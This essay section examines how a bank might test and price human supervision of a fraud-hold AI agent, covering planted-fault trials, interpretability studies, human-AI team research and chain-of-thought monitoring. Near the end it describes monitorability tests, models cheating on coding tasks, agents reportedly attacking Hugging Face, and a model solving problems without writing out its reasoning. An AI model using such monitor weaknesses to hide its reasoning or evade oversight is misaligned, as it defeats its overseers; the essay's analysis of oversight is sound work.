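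A peak-load trial repeats the planted failures during a replay of the busiest hour on record, when alerts arrive in bunches.

In a fallback exercise, the bank switches the agent off for a whole shift and people rule on the held payments. If 40 analysts each handle 15 payments an hour, they will clear 600 of the 833 that arrive each hour, and about 1,900 will be waiting after eight hours. Testers should also check whether the rulings are correct, since the analysts may be out of practice.

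The committee could judge these exercises by five measures:

| Measure | Definition | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share detected | Planted failures that the analysts identify, divided by all planted failures | All 59 planted faults, and 60% of planted single errors |
| Time to detect | Time from the first wrong ruling to the first suspicion that an analyst records | 2 hours and 30 minutes |
| Time to stop | Time from that suspicion until no more wrong payments can leave | 30 minutes |
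| Wrong overrides | Correct rulings that the analysts overturn, divided by all correct rulings they review | 2% |
| Workload | Minutes of urgent work that arrive in an hour, divided by the minutes the analysts have available | 50% |

The time to detect a fault and the time to stop it must together fit within the intervention window. The committee should look at the slowest results, not only the average. If eight faults take one hour each to detect and stop, and two take five hours each, the average is 1.8 hours, which is under a three-hour limit even though two of the ten faults exceeded it. An undetected fault has no detection time, so if the testers leave it out of the average, a team can look faster by missing the hardest faults.

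### How many failures to plant

Suppose a team misses a share p of all faults. If its results on different faults are independent, its chance of catching all of n planted faults is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A team that misses 5% of faults has a 4.8% chance of catching 59 in a row. So if the analysts catch all 59, the committee can say with 95% confidence that the analysts' miss rate is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1%, the analysts would have to catch 299 in a row. If the bank plants one fault at a time and allows three hours for each, the first test takes 177 hours, or about 22 eight-hour shifts. The second takes 897 hours.

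The 59-fault test is also hard on good teams. A team that misses only 1% of faults has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59 and failing. The committee can make the test fairer by allowing a miss or two in a longer test. All three versions in the table support the same conclusion, that the miss rate is below 5%:

| Misses allowed | Faults to plant | Chance that a team with a 1% miss rate passes |
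|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

For single wrong rulings, the bank instead wants to estimate the analysts' catch rate, because nobody expects them to catch nearly all of these errors. If the bank plants 200 wrong rulings and the analysts catch 120, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 67%. If they also review 1,000 rulings that customers have confirmed as correct, and overturn 20 of them, the interval for the rate of wrong overrides is about 1.3% to 3.1%. With a catch rate of 60%, review reduces the number of errors if the agent's error rate on the reviewed rulings is above a threshold between 2% and 5%, depending on the rate of wrong overrides. The flagged rulings have an error rate of 12%, so even this modest test would justify reviewing them.

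All these figures assume that the planted failures are independent. If the 59 faults are variations on six tricks, an analyst who has recognised a trick once will probably recognise it again, so the bank has in effect run six tests. Catching six out of six shows only that the miss rate is below about 39%. Richard and colleagues make a similar point about testing agents, where errors that depend on one another can make results look more certain than they are. The bank should therefore vary the tricks, the hours and the analysts, since testing two people on the day shift may not show how well the night shift catches faults.

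The figures are also valid only if planted faults are as hard to catch as real ones, which is more difficult to arrange. A real fault might occur twice a year. A bank that plants 59 in three months makes faults common, which makes them easier to find, but planting only two a year would make the test last about 30 years. The results are therefore probably too good, and the committee should set stricter limits in the test than it needs in service. The testers also can't plant a kind of fraud that nobody has thought of, so the miss rate applies only to faults similar to the planted ones.

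### What a maturity rating and a template can show

A committee might prefer a ready-made rating to months of tests. Manheim and Homewood offer one, a maturity model for AI supervision with five levels, adapted from a model by Microsoft:

- At level 1, a team hasn't defined its risks, publishes nothing about its controls and doesn't measure them. Manheim and Homewood regard any controls it has as "safety-washing", which gives false assurance.
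- At level 2, it has a patchy view of the risks and advertises methods that don't address the main ones.
- At level 3, it publicly and correctly matches risks to methods of supervision, but doesn't monitor all the important risks.
- At level 4, it also weighs trade-offs and documents suitable safeguards, but only for some phases of the system's life or without continuous monitoring and planned reviews.
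- At level 5, it covers all appropriate risks, including those that others have disclosed in similar systems, publishes its safeguards before even internal use, and watches for new risks.

The rating can show a committee whether the payments team has thought about what might go wrong and plans to keep looking, but not whether the analysts are competent, because no level requires anyone to have caught a planted failure. The emphasis on publication also suits fraud control badly. A bank that sensibly keeps its alert thresholds secret could get a lower rating than one that publishes them, although Manheim and Homewood elsewhere accept documentation that outsiders review in private.

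They also suggest that firms with no better measure multiply their rates of coverage, detection and remediation. At the bank, the flagged rulings contain 60% of the agent's errors, and the analysts catch 60% of those. If the bank can still correct 90% of the errors they catch, the product is 32%, or about 65 of the 200 daily errors. The measure is useful because a low rate at any stage lowers the whole score. But it doesn't count wrong overrides, so analysts who blocked every flagged payment would score a perfect detection rate for wrong releases.

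*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues, is more useful for finding out why oversight fails. It describes a loop in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. To monitor well, they need to have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need a suitable action and the ability to take it. Suppose the analysts miss a planted fault. The testers can check whether the screen showed the rise in releases, whether anyone noticed it, and whether anyone who did wrongly attributed it to a sale at a popular shop. The bank would fix the first problem with a better screen, the second with a louder alert and the third with better training.

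The framework comes with a template for writing down who oversees what, with which tools and powers. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers shared a duty that each might leave to the other. A committee could find problems like that in an afternoon, before paying for any tests. The four trials showed that people could fill in the template and learn from it, but did not show that the oversight then prevented more harm. The researchers acknowledge that testing whether oversight meets legal requirements remains difficult.

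### How to get a good score without good oversight

Any measure that decides an approval gives someone a reason to manipulate it. Suppose the committee notices that the analysts overturn 9% of the flagged rulings, takes this as a sign of care, and makes 9% a target. The bank later improves the agent, so that only 50 of the 1,000 flagged rulings are wrong. Analysts with the same skill as before would catch 30 of these errors and wrongly overturn 19 correct rulings, which makes 49 overrides. To meet the 9% target of 90, they would have to overturn 41 more rulings that look correct to them. About 40 of those would be correct, so meeting the target would add about 40 errors a day.

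A target for speed or agreement has the opposite effect. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for quickly accepting what the system proposes. The override rate is a poor target, whether the aim is to raise or lower it, because it depends on the agent as well as the analysts. The share of planted errors that analysts catch is a better target. If the committee also limits wrong overrides, analysts can't improve their score by overturning everything.

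The payments team could also manipulate a test that uses planted failures by choosing easy ones, putting its best analysts on duty, leaking the start time or retaking the test until it passes. A team that misses 5% of faults has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-fault test on a single attempt, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Langer and colleagues point out that, without concrete standards, a firm can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. The committee should therefore fix the limits before the test begins, let validators who don't report to the head of payments choose the failures, and ask to see the results of every attempt.

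## Why an interpretable system may still be hard to supervise

Planting faults for three months is slow and expensive, so a committee may prefer a rule it can apply without running a trial, such as approving only systems that people can understand. The argument for this rule is that overseers have to notice when a system goes wrong. They can't do that unless they understand how the system reaches its outputs, which requires the system to be interpretable. By this argument, an approval body that insists on supervisability should also insist on interpretability.

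Overseers clearly have to notice failures, but it is much less clear that they need to know how the system works to do so, or that an interpretable system will give them that knowledge. Even if all three claims were true, a system that people understand perfectly could still act too fast for anyone to stop.

### A readable rule and an unreadable roster

A simple trading rule buys one share when traders are offering to buy more shares at the best price than others are offering to sell, and sells one share when they are offering to buy fewer. Anyone can learn this rule in ten seconds and work out what it will do next.

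Suppose a bank runs the rule 100 times a second, and a manipulator places a huge buy order that he intends to cancel. The rule responds by buying one share each time it runs. An overseer who is watching and knows the rule thoroughly still needs ten seconds to see the problem and press the stop button. By then the bank has bought 1,000 shares at a bad price. Her understanding lets her explain the loss afterwards, but a programmed limit of 50 shares would have stopped the buying after half a second, and would work just as well on a rule nobody could read. Knight Capital's technicians had a similar problem in 2012 with a router whose rules people had written by hand.

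Suppose a neural network nobody can interpret draws up next month's roster for the fraud analysts. Two analysts must be on duty at all times, and each must have 11 hours of rest between shifts. A short program can check both requirements in a second. The manager publishes the roster two weeks ahead, so she has time to change a bad shift or go back to last month's pattern. She can catch and correct these errors without knowing anything about the network.

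The program finds only the errors that someone thought to check for. If the network gives one analyst most of the weekend nights, the roster still passes, and the analyst may reasonably want to know why they were given those shifts. But the example shows that people can supervise an opaque system if they can compare its outputs with something independent of the system.

The bank can check the fraud-hold agent's releases this way more easily than its blocks, because it seldom learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Knowing how the agent reached its decision is therefore more useful for blocks.

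### When a clear model hid a large mistake

A readable model may not give people an understanding of how it works, even when that understanding would help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a simple model.

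The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two facts about each apartment (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and they saw either the model's formula or only its predictions. The two versions of the model made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. After ten practice apartments, participants priced 12 more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

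People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model, although everyone would have done better on average by following their model. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's prediction was much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the $350,000 in the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

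A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. In a third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this on another 800 people, half of whom saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The clear model again made people worse at correcting the mistake when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when they saw one.

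These results suggest some simple precautions for the bank. Analysts could record their own view of a payment before they see the agent's ruling, and the screen could hide the formula until they ask for it. A warning about unusual payments would also help, but only if a program can recognise them, and the payments in the Friday fault looked ordinary.

The participants were members of the public who were new to the model. An analyst who has used the same scorecard for five years can probably read it easily, so the clear model's disadvantage may shrink with practice. But a real scorecard may well have more than eight factors, and in the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-factor formula made less accurate estimates than any other group that had a model.

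### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

Instead of showing analysts the whole model, the bank could explain each ruling. Many studies had found that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will look helpful, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

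The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Some workers saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%. Adding highlights explaining the AI's preferred answer gave 88%, not a significant difference. On both the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the preferred answer tended to help people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, opposite effects that can't be seen in the overall accuracy figures. Book reviews were a partial exception, since explanations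 improved accuracy by 5% on the reviews that the AI misjudged. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, which may have taught them to be careful.

The same thing could happen at the bank. Suppose explanations make the analysts more accepting of the 1,000 flagged rulings, so that they catch 50% of the errors instead of 60% and wrongly overturn 1% of the correct rulings instead of 2%. The bank would end an ordinary day with 149 errors instead of 146, and the committee might think the explanations harmless. But if a fault raised the number of wrong rulings in the flagged pile from 120 to 300, analysts with explanations would leave 157 errors in the pile instead of 134, because they would be less suspicious when more of the rulings were wrong.

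Research from 2025 supports this finding but also qualifies it. Lumbroso describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. In an earlier experiment that Lumbroso also cites, highlighting the important features didn't help, but showing people similar examples did. The 2025 study *Confirmation bias* found that meaningful help was hard to provide, which is a reason not to expect too much from any of these designs.

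The form of an explanation therefore seems to matter a good deal. An analyst has nothing to investigate if the explanation is "Blocked because of the word 'invoice'". If it is "Blocked because three customers have reported this recipient", she can open the three complaints and see whether they concern another person with the same name.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes between explaining an opaque model and using a model that people can read. She argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm to society. She wants designers to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where these might replace opaque ones.

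The experiments on explanations support her argument about opaque models. If an explanation makes wrong advice more convincing, adding one to an opaque system may be worse than adding nothing. The apartment experiments are harder to reconcile with her argument, because that model was a simple formula of the kind she recommends. But the participants only had to correct individual predictions, and other people use a readable model for other purposes.

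Validators can read an interpretable model to find out where it will fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that their formula put a very high value on bathrooms, so they invented a one-bedroom apartment with three of them. They chose this test by looking at the same number that seems to have distracted their participants. A validator who reads a fraud scorecard might notice that it deducts 20 points of suspicion for long-standing customers, and then test what happens when a criminal takes over an old account. With an opaque agent, she has to think of this test unaided, or hope that her sample includes such a case. She can also check whether a readable model uses a forbidden factor such as race, or a substitute for it such as a postcode.

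Customers need reasons they can act on. If a bank tells a tenant that it blocked his deposit because the landlord's account is six days old, he can respond, for example by sending the bank his lease. But if a separate program produced that reason by approximating an opaque agent, the deposit may stay blocked after he sends the lease, because the agent was reacting to something else.

Lumbroso proposes that each important decision come with a condition under which it would have gone the other way, stated so that an outsider can test it. This standard doesn't require a readable model. At the bank, a validator could resubmit the tenant's payment with the account age changed to six months. If the agent still blocks it, the stated reason was false or incomplete. She could repeat this for 200 blocked payments a month and report how many reasons failed. Reasoning that a language model writes out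 needs the same test, since the text may not show what produced the decision. Lumbroso supports the proposal mainly with examples from his own projects, so it is unclear how well it would work with 20,000 decisions a day.

A readable model makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. Suppose the bank blocks any payment that scores 50 or more, and each fraudulent payment on Friday scored 48. An engineer could see which deduction kept the score below 50 and calculate how many genuine payments would be blocked if that deduction were smaller. With a neural network, she can resubmit the payments with small changes until the decision changes, but this takes longer, and a repair may change decisions on payments she didn't try.

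The Financial Stability Board discusses compensating controls as an alternative to explainable systems, but they do little for any of these three groups. The argument for interpretability is therefore stronger for validating an agent, giving reasons for its decisions and repairing it than for supervising it while it runs.

### What a readable copy costs

A bank with a good opaque agent could try to make a readable version of it by distillation. Engineers run the agent on many cases, record its decisions and train a simple model to imitate them. They usually measure success by fidelity, which is how closely the simple model matches the agent.

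Fidelity can be misleading when some decisions matter more than others. Suppose one copy differs from the agent on 20 payments out of 1,000, and each difference costs $10. Another differs on only five, but each costs $2,000. The second copy has a fidelity of 99.5%, compared with 98% for the first, yet it loses $10,000 while the first loses $200.

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, designed a method for this problem. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward the action would bring than the original policy's average in the same situation. The method looks for the copy that maximises

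J − ηL,

where J is the average advantage of the copy's actions, L adds up the squared differences between the probabilities that the copy and the original give to each action, and η determines how much close imitation counts. The copy can then differ from the original where the choice hardly matters, but pays a high price for differing where it does. The method needs only a fixed record of the original's behaviour and estimates of how good each possible action was.

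The researchers tried it on a learned agent that traded a financial instrument using a large set of decision trees. The copy followed the simple trading rule described earlier, buying when the best buy orders outweigh the best sell orders and selling when they don't. The researchers plot the copy's profit beside the original's and call the result satisfactory, but they don't state how often the two agreed or what percentage of the profit the copy lost. They also ignored transaction costs, which might well eliminate the profit of a rule that trades so often. A committee would need all three figures before it replaced the original with the copy.

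In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) studied call options on the S&P 500 index, which usually lose value when the index falls. An investor can offset this risk by betting against the index. The standard Black-Scholes formula gives the size of the bet as a ratio between 0 and 1. Zernikov trained neural networks to choose this ratio each day, tested them on data from 2015 to 2023, and searched for short formulas that imitated them.

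For 2017, the copy's ratio was the Black-Scholes ratio plus m − 1.045, where m is the forward price of the index divided by the price at which the option lets its owner buy. If the two prices are equal and the Black-Scholes ratio is 0.53, the copy's ratio is 0.485. Over the nine years, the copies' ratios differed from the networks' by 0.021 on average, and the correlation between them was 0.995.

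Most of this apparently near-perfect agreement comes from Black-Scholes, which the copies already contain. The networks themselves departed from Black-Scholes by an average of 0.009 to 0.052, depending on the year, so an error of 0.021 is large compared with what they had learned. The comparison is rough, because positive and negative departures partly cancel out in those averages.

The copies nevertheless did better than the networks on average, on a score that penalised daily losses and ignored gains. Fitting a short formula probably removed some of the networks' random quirks. In 2022, when the index fell by about 20%, the networks scored worse than Black-Scholes and the copies scored worse still. Zernikov also assumed that trading was free, so the results don't show what the networks or the copies would earn in practice.

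The 2022 loss shows both the value and the limits of a readable formula. A reader can see from the formula that the 2017 copy usually bets less against the index than Black-Scholes does, so it gives less protection when the index and the option fall together. The two fell together in 54.7% of the trading intervals in 2022. Nobody could have learned that frequency from the formula beforehand, but an overseer who had read it would have known to track how often the two fell together, and could have switched to Black-Scholes when it became common.

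Engineers can also train a readable policy directly. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for intraday photovoltaic trading* (Abate, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for solar power producers in Denmark and Sweden, who pay when their output differs from what they promised the day before. The policy is mostly a weighted sum of market data, with a small neural network added. It reduced these costs by about €19,900 a year for a 10-megawatt plant, or 20%. A purely linear policy trained to copy an optimiser's past decisions did well when the market resembled the training period but broke down when the market changed. This suggests caution about imitation, although the optimiser had been given the actual prices in advance, which made its decisions unusually hard to imitate from the information available at the time. None of the five benchmarks was a fully opaque policy, so the study doesn't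 measure how much profit the readable design gave up.

### Reading the copy while the original decides

A bank might keep its opaque agent and give analysts a readable copy to help them understand it. Even if the two agree on 99% of payments, they may differ on a new type of fraud, because the copy learned from the agent's past rulings, which include no examples of it. The copy might block these payments while the agent releases them. An analyst who studied the copy would then wrongly conclude that the bank was safe from this fraud.

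Comparing the agent's decisions with the copy's may not alert the bank to the Friday fault. The engineers trained the copy to repeat the agent's decisions, including the wrong ones, so it may well release the same payments, and the bank would then get no alert. If the copy did not release them, the fault would raise disagreements between the two from about eight an hour to 58, which should set off an alert.

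Unless the bank deploys the copy, overseers who read it are not reading the system that makes the decisions. But if the deployed copy gets 1.3% of its rulings wrong instead of 1%, it makes 60 more errors a day, which cost $24,000. Suppose that reading the copy before launch would reveal the weakness behind the Friday fault. The branch with one analyst would avoid a loss of $1.28 million, which is what the extra errors cost in 53 days, so the copy would pay for itself only if it prevented about seven such faults a year. The branch with a night shift would avoid a loss of $40,000, which is less than the extra errors cost in two days. A more accurate copy would cost less, but in this example the bank should probably spend its money on a night shift first.

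If the bank deploys the copy, the committee needs new evidence. The validators measured the error rate and planted faults while the agent was making the decisions, and the copy may fail on different payments.

### Which understanding each task needs

Instead of asking whether a system is interpretable, a committee could list the tasks that people have to do and ask what they need to understand for each one. For the fraud-hold agent, the list might look like this:

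| Task | What the person has to understand | Does the model have to be readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a single ruling | The facts of the case, from a source other than the agent | No |
| Notice a fault | How the agent normally behaves with each type of payment | No |
| Stop the agent | What the stop covers and who takes over | No |
| Validate the agent before launch | Which untested cases it is likely to get wrong | Not strictly, but an opaque model needs many more tests |
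| Give a customer a reason | What would have changed this ruling | No, if validators have tested the stated reasons |
| Repair the agent after a failure | What caused the error, and what else a repair would change | Usually, unless the bank can run without the agent during a long investigation |

The committee should require a readable model when a task depends on knowing how the model works and there is no other way to find out. It should also ask for evidence that the people concerned can use what they read, because participants in the apartment experiments could see the formula and still missed the mistake.

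Under this rule, the committee might let an opaque agent release payments by itself, because customers can confirm them and analysts can watch the totals. For blocks, it would require stated reasons that pass the validators' tests. If the agent's reasons failed, the bank could have people decide which payments to block. The agent blocks about 3,200 payments a day, so at four minutes each, people would need 31 analysts to do this work.

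## What supervisability costs in performance

At $40 an hour, having people decide the 3,200 daily blocks would cost the bank about $3.1 million a year in reviewing time. The bank would pay this because its committee won't let the agent decide the blocks, although it could. Requiring supervisability can also force a bank to choose a less accurate model, make customers wait, or accept that analysts will overturn some correct rulings. The committee should estimate these four effects separately, because the bank can often reduce one without changing the others.

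| Cost | Example | Price a year |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker model | The bank picks an agent that is wrong 1.1% of the time instead of 1.0% | $2.9 million |
| Narrower permitted actions | People decide every block | $3.1 million |
| Delay | Each of 16,800 daily releases waits a day for the customer to confirm it, which costs $1 in lost custom | $6.1 million |
| Mistaken corrections | Analysts who review 1,000 flagged rulings a day wrongly overturn 18, at $100 each | $0.7 million |

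The $1 cost of delay is a guess, but even a small cost per payment adds up when it applies to every release, right or wrong. Delay can also come before launch. If a new agent would save $8,000 a day, a three-month trial with planted faults costs the bank $720,000 in lost savings. AI developers face delays too. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused certain training runs for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and held back one large run until 28 August while it put stricter safety and security requirements in place.

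### A cooling system inside tighter limits

Narrower limits do not necessarily ruin a system's performance. In 2016, a learned system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators applied them by hand. The operators found this took too much effort, so by 2018 the system was setting the controls itself.

DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system discarded settings whose predicted effects were too uncertain and any that broke the operators' safety limits. The local control system then checked the chosen settings against its own limits. Operators could return control to the older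 rules at any time.

DeepMind restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and acknowledged that this gave up some energy savings. The system still saved about 30% on average, up from 12% at launch. This shows that a tightly limited controller can be well worth having, but measuring how much more it could have saved would require running the same controller with wider limits.

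A similar filter can limit a trading agent. In *Tail-Safe Hedging*, Zhang (2025) trained an agent to offset the risk of options. When the agent proposes a trade that breaks a limit, the filter substitutes the closest permitted trade and records which limit applied. Zhang reports that this reduced extreme losses and preserved typical performance, though only in simulated markets.

Lucius, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent gave up little return when it could trade only every 20 to 25 days, partly because each trade costs money. Their results are very uncertain. This rule would also give overseers weeks between trades to question a position.

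### When supervision improves the results

Sometimes there is no trade-off between supervisability and performance. Reviewing the 1,000 flagged rulings removes more errors than it adds, and it saves the bank $28,800 a day if the analysts catch the errors in time. The analysts' own mistakes cost $1,800 a day and their time about $2,700, so the bank gains roughly $8.9 million a year.

Experiments suggest that pairing people with AI does not automatically improve performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 effect sizes. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper expresses the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results.

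People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the loss would be about 2.3 points.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the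 more the bank's agent outperforms its analysts, the more case-by-case review will reduce performance.

Newer AI systems have not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers themselves at each stage. Results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the analysis can't show that dividing the task caused the improvement.

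Neither study covers every form of supervision. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 study, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. An analyst who instead watches hourly totals and stops the agent when they look wrong doesn't overturn any correct rulings on an ordinary day. Both studies also measure average performance, which is little guide to rare disasters. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may be worth including people who prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

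### A choice between two agents

Suppose the bank can choose between two fraud-hold agents. Agent A retrains itself every night on the latest payments and is wrong on 1.0% of them. Agent B stays frozen between approvals and is wrong on 1.1%. B makes 20 more errors a day, which cost $8,000 a day, or $2.92 million a year.

A's nightly changes also alter its usual pattern of releases, so the analysts have no stable count to compare a bad day with. If A breaks down, they find out from customers' complaints and stop it after 20 days, whereas an alert lets them stop B within a day. Either breakdown adds 1,800 errors a day, which cost $720,000 a day.

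| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors a day | 200 | 220 |
| Length of a breakdown | 20 days | 1 day |
| Loss from a breakdown | $14.4 million | $0.72 million |

B therefore saves $13.68 million per breakdown. If each agent has the same probability p of one breakdown in a year, B has the lower expected cost when

p × 13.68 > 2.92,

which means that p must be above about 21%, or roughly one breakdown every five years. At 10%, A would be cheaper by about $1.55 million a year, even though it is much harder to supervise.

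A and B may not be equally likely to break down, since a frozen agent could be more vulnerable when fraudsters change their methods. But a breakdown of B costs so little that if A breaks down in 25% of years, B is still cheaper unless it breaks down in about 94% of years.

Before choosing, the committee should ask whether the vendor can make A easier to supervise. Suppose a version of A that retrains weekly gets 1.02% of payments wrong and lets analysts stop a breakdown within three days. This version would cost $584,000 a year more than A but save $12.24 million per breakdown, so it would beat A if the chance of a breakdown is above about 5% a year. It would also beat B unless there are more than 1.6 breakdowns a year, so the committee could largely avoid the hard choice between A and B.

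### When nobody knows the probability

The 21% threshold is of limited use if the committee can't estimate p. Suppose A has run for three years without a breakdown. If breakdowns happened at random once a year on average, a bank would still have about a 5% chance of going three years without one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.21 a year, the bank would need 14 years without a breakdown, and by then both the agent and the fraud would have changed.

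The committee can learn more about how long a breakdown would last, by planting faults. The answer may change the decision:

| Days before the bank stops A | B's saving per breakdown | Probability above which B is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.88 million | None: B needs more than one breakdown a year |
| 10 | $6.48 million | 45% |
| 20 | $13.68 million | 21% |
| 40 | $28.08 million | 10% |

The committee could also compare how much it might regret each choice. If it thinks p is between 5% and 50%, A could cost up to $3.92 million a year more than B, and B could cost up to $2.24 million a year more than A. The committee would choose B to limit its largest possible regret. But the head of payments could reverse this result by persuading the committee that the range is 2% to 30%, so the committee would still have to judge the probability.

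Using expected cost also means treating a loss of $14.4 million as exactly 20 times as bad as a loss of $720,000. That is reasonable only if the bank can absorb both. If every dollar lost beyond $10 million costs the bank two dollars, because it has to borrow on bad terms, a breakdown of A costs $18.8 million and the threshold falls to 16%. If a breakdown would close the bank, or customers would never recover their savings, saving a few million dollars in an ordinary year may not justify any appreciable risk.

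The committee also has a reason to start with B because the losses from a breakdown of A are irreversible. If it later learns that breakdowns are very rare, it can switch to A, at a cost of $2.92 million for each year it used B.

The committee could also cap the acceptable loss from one breakdown. A cap of $5 million would exclude A, however unlikely a breakdown is. A less rigid approach uses expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, which Zhang trained the hedging agent to reduce. Suppose the committee looks only at the worst 5% of years, and a breakdown happens in 2% of all years. Two-fifths of the worst years then include a breakdown. Counting only costs beyond A's ordinary errors, the average is $5.76 million under A and $3.21 million under B. By this measure, B is better whenever p is above about 1%, whereas the threshold for expected cost is 21%.

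A committee that cares mainly about the worst years can therefore reasonably accept supervision that looks wasteful on average. But the cap protects the bank only against anticipated breakdowns. A fault that also silenced B's alert might run for 20 days too.

### Monitorability and its tax

Developers can supervise agents built on language models partly by reading the reasoning, known as a chain of thought, that many of these models write before they act. A monitor, which may be a person or another model, checks this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The model's monitorability is how well a monitor can predict misbehaviour from the written reasoning. For example, if a fraud-hold agent wrote that it was releasing a doubtful payment to avoid a complaint, a monitor could hold the payment.

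*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats legibility (whether a human can follow the reasoning) as only one part of monitorability, because legible reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan and colleagues, proposes three kinds of test. In the first, researchers change a question slightly, for instance by adding that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and check whether the monitor can tell that this influenced the model. In the second, the monitor has to find one of a problem's few known solutions in the model's reasoning. In the third, researchers can tell from the result that the model misbehaved, for instance by cheating on a programming task, and check whether the monitor recognised this from the reasoning. The scoring counts false alarms as well as misses, so a monitor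 that flags everything gets no credit.

Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar performance with better monitorability. The smaller model needs more computation in total, and OpenAI calls this extra computation the "monitorability tax".

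The tax lets a developer get supervisability by spending money and time instead of accepting more errors. If the tax were one cent per payment, the bank would pay $73,000 a year, a fortieth of what B's extra errors cost. At one cent per request, a developer that answered a billion requests a day would pay $10 million a day, so it would have a much stronger reason to avoid the tax.

Before accepting a loss in performance, a developer needs to know that the tests measure monitorability well. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (2026), an independent critique, calls the suite valuable but argues that only the third kind of test shows whether monitors detect harmful actions. Even in that kind of test, the labels can be wrong. One programming task had a 96-character limit meant to make an honest solution impossible, but a model found a valid solution in 93. The test would label this solution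 as cheating, so a monitor that correctly found no cheating would get a lower score.

The critique also reports a hint test on 445 science questions, of which only about 16% or 17% were usable for any one model. The usable questions can differ between models, so a small difference between two models' scores may not mean much.

### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI faced a version of this trade-off when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease "substantial". In Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called it extremely concerning that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems without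 writing out its thinking.

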